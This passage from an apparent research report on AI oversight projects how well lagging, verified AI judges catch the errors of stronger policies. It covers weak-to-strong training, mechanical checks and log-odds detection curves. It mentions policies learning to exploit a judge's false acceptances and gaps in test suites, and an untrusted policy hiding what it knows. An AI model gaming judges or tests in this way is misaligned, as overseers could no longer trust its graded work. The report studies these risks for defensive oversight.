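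That policy had 8 billion parameters and the larger model had 120 billion, so being much larger than the policy didn't protect the judge. Ordinary accuracy tests run before training also failed to predict which judge would work better. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement with the larger model, slightly above the 85.9 of a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning. Yet the larger model rated policies trained on the 14-billion-parameter judge poorly and those trained on the smaller one highly.

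### Weak labels that still teach

There is good evidence on the other side. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a strong model can learn from a weaker one and end up better than its teacher, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure, researchers train a small model on true labels, have it label new examples, and train a large model on those weak labels. They then train another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could have done. The measure of success is:

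performance gap recovered = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on true labels − weak model)

If a weak model scores 60%, a strong model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same strong model trained on true labels scores 90%, the strong model trained on weak labels has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. GPT-2 and GPT-4 came out four years apart, which is far longer than the verification times this report considers.

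Recent methods do better by throwing away bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network on some true labels to predict when the weak model is reliable, and keeps only the labels predicted to be reliable. In several subjects, strong models trained on the remaining labels did almost as well as those trained on true labels. The gains compound when the method is repeated with each student as the next teacher. But *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* points to large experiments in which adding more weak labels eventually destroyed the benefit, even between models with a wide capability gap.

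These results come from a different set-up than the failures under training, so the two need not conflict. In weak-to-strong training, the weak model labels a fixed set of examples, and the strong model cannot search for mistakes in the labels. When a developer rewards a policy for answers that a judge accepts, the policy writes the answers itself, and training reinforces those the judge wrongly accepts.

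So a developer with an old judge might push back the point of failure a long way by collecting verdicts once and training on the most trustworthy ones, instead of letting the policy train against the judge continuously. The developer would still need some true labels to learn which verdicts to trust. The approach also assumes that the strong model already has partial knowledge of the right answers and isn't trying to hide them, and a developer with an untrusted policy can't rely on the second assumption.

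### Tasks with mechanical checks

For some tasks, the developer doesn't need an AI judge. A program can compare a final answer with a known one, run a piece of code or check a formal proof, and its error rates don't rise just because frontier models improve. A reliable check removes all four limits on these tasks. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, peak accuracy was 4.7 points higher with such a check than with the AI judge.

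A policy can learn the gaps even in a mechanical check. Rad and colleagues point out that software tests cover only some of the cases a program must handle, and that coverage is likely to get worse as problems get harder. A test suite that passes a broken program makes a systematic false acceptance, the kind of error that led to plateaus and collapse in the arithmetic experiments. Kenton and colleagues also found that reward dropped much more between practice problems and new ones with the mechanical check than with the AI judge, though they could not explain why.

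Mechanical checks also cover little of what a developer most wants to judge at the frontier. A program can confirm that an experiment's code runs, and perhaps that its statistics are correct, but not that the experiment was worth doing. A developer can narrow the judge's job by using programs to check every part of a research project that they can, but this leaves the judge with the parts where labels are scarcest and its errors are hardest to measure.

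## A three-year projection under five assumptions

This projection is an illustration, not a forecast. It combines the lag formulas with the measured accuracy of judges, and some of the numbers that connect them are assumptions.

At the start, the developer's frontier models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index and verification takes nine months, so the newest trusted judge is 10.5 points behind. The table projects this gap over three years under five assumptions about verification and growth.

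| Assumption | What happens | Gap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | Every model takes nine months, with several under way at once | 10.5 |
| Lengthening verification | Each later year of release adds six months (v = 0.5) | 24.5 |
| One team, every model | A model arrives every three months and the team finishes one every nine | 38.5 |
| Trust ceiling | No further model passes | 52.5 |
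| Faster frontier | AI speeds up the frontier, and six of the nine months of verification, by a factor of 2, 5 or 10 | 14, 24.5 or 42 |

If the speed-up stays the same, the gap reaches the three values in the last row well within three years and then stays there. In the three rows above it, the gap starts growing on the first day. This is a pessimistic assumption for the ceiling, because it means that none of the models already under verification will pass. If they all passed, the gap would end at 42.

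Lengthening verification leads to long waits, even though its effect looks mild in the table. By the end of the third year, the newest trusted judge has taken 21 months to verify, and a model released that day would take more than two and a half years to verify.

### From points to missed errors

The projection converts these gaps into judging accuracy using two measurements by Zhou and colleagues. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The next step is to place the three models on Epoch's index.

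Epoch AI scores Llama-3.1-8B at 115.4 and Qwen2.5-72B at 129.1, so the judge was about 14 points stronger than the weaker policy. The 90% intervals are wide (104 to 121 for Llama and 123 to 131 for Qwen), but the difference is also 14 points in two other versions of the index.

Qwen3-32B has no score in that data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that coverage of smaller models is spottier because frontier models get priority. The much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B scores 139.6, which is 10.6 points above the judge. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct (Jul 2025)* lists a score of 137 for another Alibaba model from the same week, possibly Qwen3-32B.

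The projection therefore assumes that the two policies were 25 points apart and that the judge was midway between them. This puts the gap at −12.5 points for Llama, where the judge was the stronger model, and +12.5 for Qwen3-32B.

A straight line through the two percentages would reach zero at a gap of about 21 points and then turn negative, which is impossible. The projection instead draws the line in log-odds, the logarithm of the share of errors caught divided by the share missed:

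log-odds of catching an error = −0.416 − 0.0936 × gap

Epoch AI uses the same kind of curve to relate a model's index score to its expected score on a benchmark. This is a precedent for the curve's shape, but Epoch's curve describes how well models solve problems rather than judge answers.

On this line, a judge as capable as the policy catches 40% of the policy's errors. Each 7.4-point increase in the gap halves the odds of catching an error, and the frontier advances that far in about six months at the current rate. If the judge accepts 95% of correct answers, its verdicts become uninformative when it catches only 5% of wrong ones, which happens at a gap of about 27 points.

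| Assumption (illustrative) | Gap after three years | Errors caught | Accuracy cost | Time until the gap reaches 27 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | 10.5 | 20% | 10 | Never |
| Lengthening verification | 24.5 | 6% | 17 | 3.5 years |
| One team, every model | 38.5 | 2% | 19 | 1.8 years |
| Trust ceiling | 52.5 | 0.5% | 20 | 1.2 years |
| Frontier twice as fast | 14 | 15% | 12 | Never |
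| Frontier five times as fast | 24.5 | 6% | 17 | Never |
| Frontier ten times as fast | 42 | 1% | 19 | About 2 months |

The accuracy loss is in percentage points of balanced accuracy, compared with a judge of the policy's own generation that also accepts 95% of correct answers. The two-month figure in the last row is calculated as if the tenfold speed-up arrives all at once.

The judge performs poorly even at the starting gap of 10.5 points. If the policy gives 1,000 answers and 800 are correct, the judge rejects 40 of the 200 wrong answers and 40 of the correct ones, so a rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. At a gap of 24.5 points, the judge rejects only about 12 wrong answers but still rejects 40 correct ones.

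Accuracy falls more slowly as the gap widens. The first 10.5 points of gap lower it by 10 percentage points, and the next 42 lower it by only 10 more. The total loss can't go much above 20 percentage points because the frontier-generation judge itself misses 60% of the errors. A developer that tracked only this loss would see it double and then level off while the judge went from weak to useless.

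A faster frontier does less damage than a ceiling or a queue unless the speed-up is large. At the 13.7-point gap implied by METR's estimate for Anthropic, the judge catches 16% of errors. The steady gap reaches 27 points only at a speed-up of about 5.7. These results hold only if AI speeds up most of the verification work as much as it speeds up the research.

### Which input matters most

The next table shows the effect of halving and doubling each input, one at a time. The slope is the 0.0936 in the formula, and detection at equal capability stays at 40% when the slope changes.

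| Change (illustrative) | Errors caught, constant lag | Years to no information, lengthening verification | Years, one team | Years, trust ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| V halved, to 4.5 months | 29% | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| V doubled, to 18 months | 8% | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| g or the slope halved | 29% | 9.3 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| g or the slope doubled | 8% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

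The frontier growth rate, g, and the slope share a row because only their product affects the result. Every gap in the projection is proportional to g, and the formula multiplies the gap by the slope.

With a constant lag, V matters exactly as much as the other two. Under a trust ceiling it matters less, because it affects only how far behind the judge was when progress stopped. Halving V then shortens the lag by about four and a half months, while halving g shortens it by almost two years. A single team gains much more from faster verification, because its queue also grows more slowly.

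Of the three, the slope probably matters most, because it affects the projection as much as g does and is much less certain. Its estimate comes from one judge, two policies and a guess about where one of those policies belongs on the scale. For g, developers have a record of frontier growth, although growth can change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, so a doubling of g would not be unprecedented.

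That guess may well be too high. Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3's non-thinking mode, which answers without extended reasoning. For a later version of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, Epoch AI scores the thinking model at 144.8, almost 6 points above the non-thinking model's 139.0. If Qwen3-32B in non-thinking mode was only 5 points stronger than the judge, and the gap for Llama is the measured 13.7 points, the line becomes about a third steeper and starts lower. The judge would then catch 9% of errors at a gap of 10.5 points, and its verdicts would become uninformative at about 16. Under a ceiling, the developer would reach that point in less than five months.

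Scores on ordinary benchmarks also suggest that the line could be steeper. In Epoch's data, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-70B were 18 points apart on the index and scored 17% and 70% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge's detection rate changed by almost the same amount over an assumed 25 index points. On a harder set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 6% and GPT-5, which is 21 index points higher, scored 91%. That rise is more than two and a half times as steep as the line. Error detection may not behave like a benchmark score, but doubling the slope is a reasonable test.

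The result depends more on which assumption about verification is true than on any of these changes. With the same values of V, g and the slope, the judge catches 20% of errors after three years if the lag is constant and 0.5% if there is a ceiling.

### How the line does on other judges

Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians grade competition proofs, which provide a rough test of the line. The three models that wrote the proofs average about 146 on Epoch's index, and each judge's gap is the difference between that average and its own score. A judge's balanced accuracy also sets a minimum for the share of flawed proofs it caught. For example, a judge with a balanced accuracy of 83.9% caught at least 67.8% of the flawed proofs, even if it accepted every correct one.

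| Judge | Index score | Errors caught, according to the line | Errors caught in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 49% | at least 79% |
| o3 | 147 | 42% | at least 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 138 | 23% | about 20% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 137 | 22% | at least 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 129 | 12% | at least 22% |

The line is close for GPT-4.1 but too low for every other model, especially the three reasoning models. GPT-4.1 caught about a fifth of the errors and gpt-oss-20B caught more than two-thirds, though their index scores are nearly the same. Both of the measurements behind the line come from a judge without reasoning training, but any judge that a developer verifies in the next three years will probably have had it.

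So we can rerun the projection using a line with the same slope that passes through gpt-oss-20B's result. On this line, a judge as capable as the model it evaluates would catch 83% of errors.

| Gap (illustrative) | Errors caught, original line | Errors caught, reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 20% | 65% |
| 24.5 | 6% | 33% |
| 38.5 | 2% | 12% |
| 52.5 | 0.5% | 3% |

The point of no information rises from 27 points to about 48. The developer would reach it in eight years with lengthening verification, in about four with a single team, and still in only 2.7 under a ceiling. This version is much more encouraging for a developer that can keep its lag constant, but it hardly changes the outcome for one that can't verify any new models.

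It may also be too encouraging. The slope is still the old one, because nobody has measured how quickly a reasoning judge gets worse across a wide range of policies. Most solutions also failed the unusually strict proof standard, and a judge that rejects most solutions does well on error detection in such a test. Balanced accuracy corrects for this only if there are enough correct solutions to measure reliably how often the judge accepts them.

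### Other ways the line may mislead

The two measurements cover gaps from −12.5 to 12.5 points. In the main projection, only the constant lag stays within that range. The others require extrapolation, although a doubling of the frontier's speed falls just outside the range. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, meaning a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The projection depends on this being true over a long distance, because its judge scored 129 and the best public models now score about 174.

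The lowest detection rates are probably not realistic. A judge that rejects 5% of correct answers would presumably also reject some wrong answers by chance, so its detection rate might level off near 5% instead of falling to 0.5%. Or it might accept more answers of every kind, as judges in the experiment did with the strongest policies. At 98% acceptance, the point of no information moves from a gap of 27 points to one of 37, and at 99% to one of 45. The judge would be no more useful as a filter at those gaps, because it would accept nearly every answer.

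Harder work has the opposite effect, because it lowers the acceptance rate without consistently changing how many errors judges catch. If the acceptance rate fell to 90%, verdicts would become uninformative at 19 points. Reaching that point would take about seven months under a ceiling and less than two years with lengthening verification.

The formula also assumes that only the difference between judge and policy matters. In the experiment, though, the judge stayed the same while the policies changed. The projection has both improving and assumes that each point the judge gains offsets a point the policy gains. There are reasons to doubt this, including the finding that a strong judge and a weak one caught increasingly similar shares of errors as policies improved. Suppose each point the judge gains offsets only half a point of the policy's gain. With a constant lag, both gain 42 points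 in three years, and detection on the original line falls from 20% to about 3% even though the gap remains 10.5.

Both measurements come from problems with checkable answers, and nobody knows the slope for research proposals. It could be steeper, because the judge can't work out the answer itself and compare. But the gap may be narrower for research. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists chess puzzles, mathematics problems and software repairs among the tests Epoch runs itself, and these require a model to do a task rather than assess someone else's attempt.

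None of the policies had trained against the judge, either. If such training cut detection by two-thirds, as in the earlier example, the constant-lag judge would catch about 7% of errors instead of 20%.

A developer could replace most of these assumptions with its own measurements. It could have its last four or five trusted judges grade the same labelled answers from the newest policy, which would show how much each generation of judge improves on the last. Repeating this with an older policy would show how much of the decline comes from the policy. To measure a detection rate of 20% to within 5 points, the developer needs about 250 wrong answers, or about 1,250 answers from a policy that is right 80% of the time. The judges can all share one set of labels per policy, so adding another judge requires no new labels.
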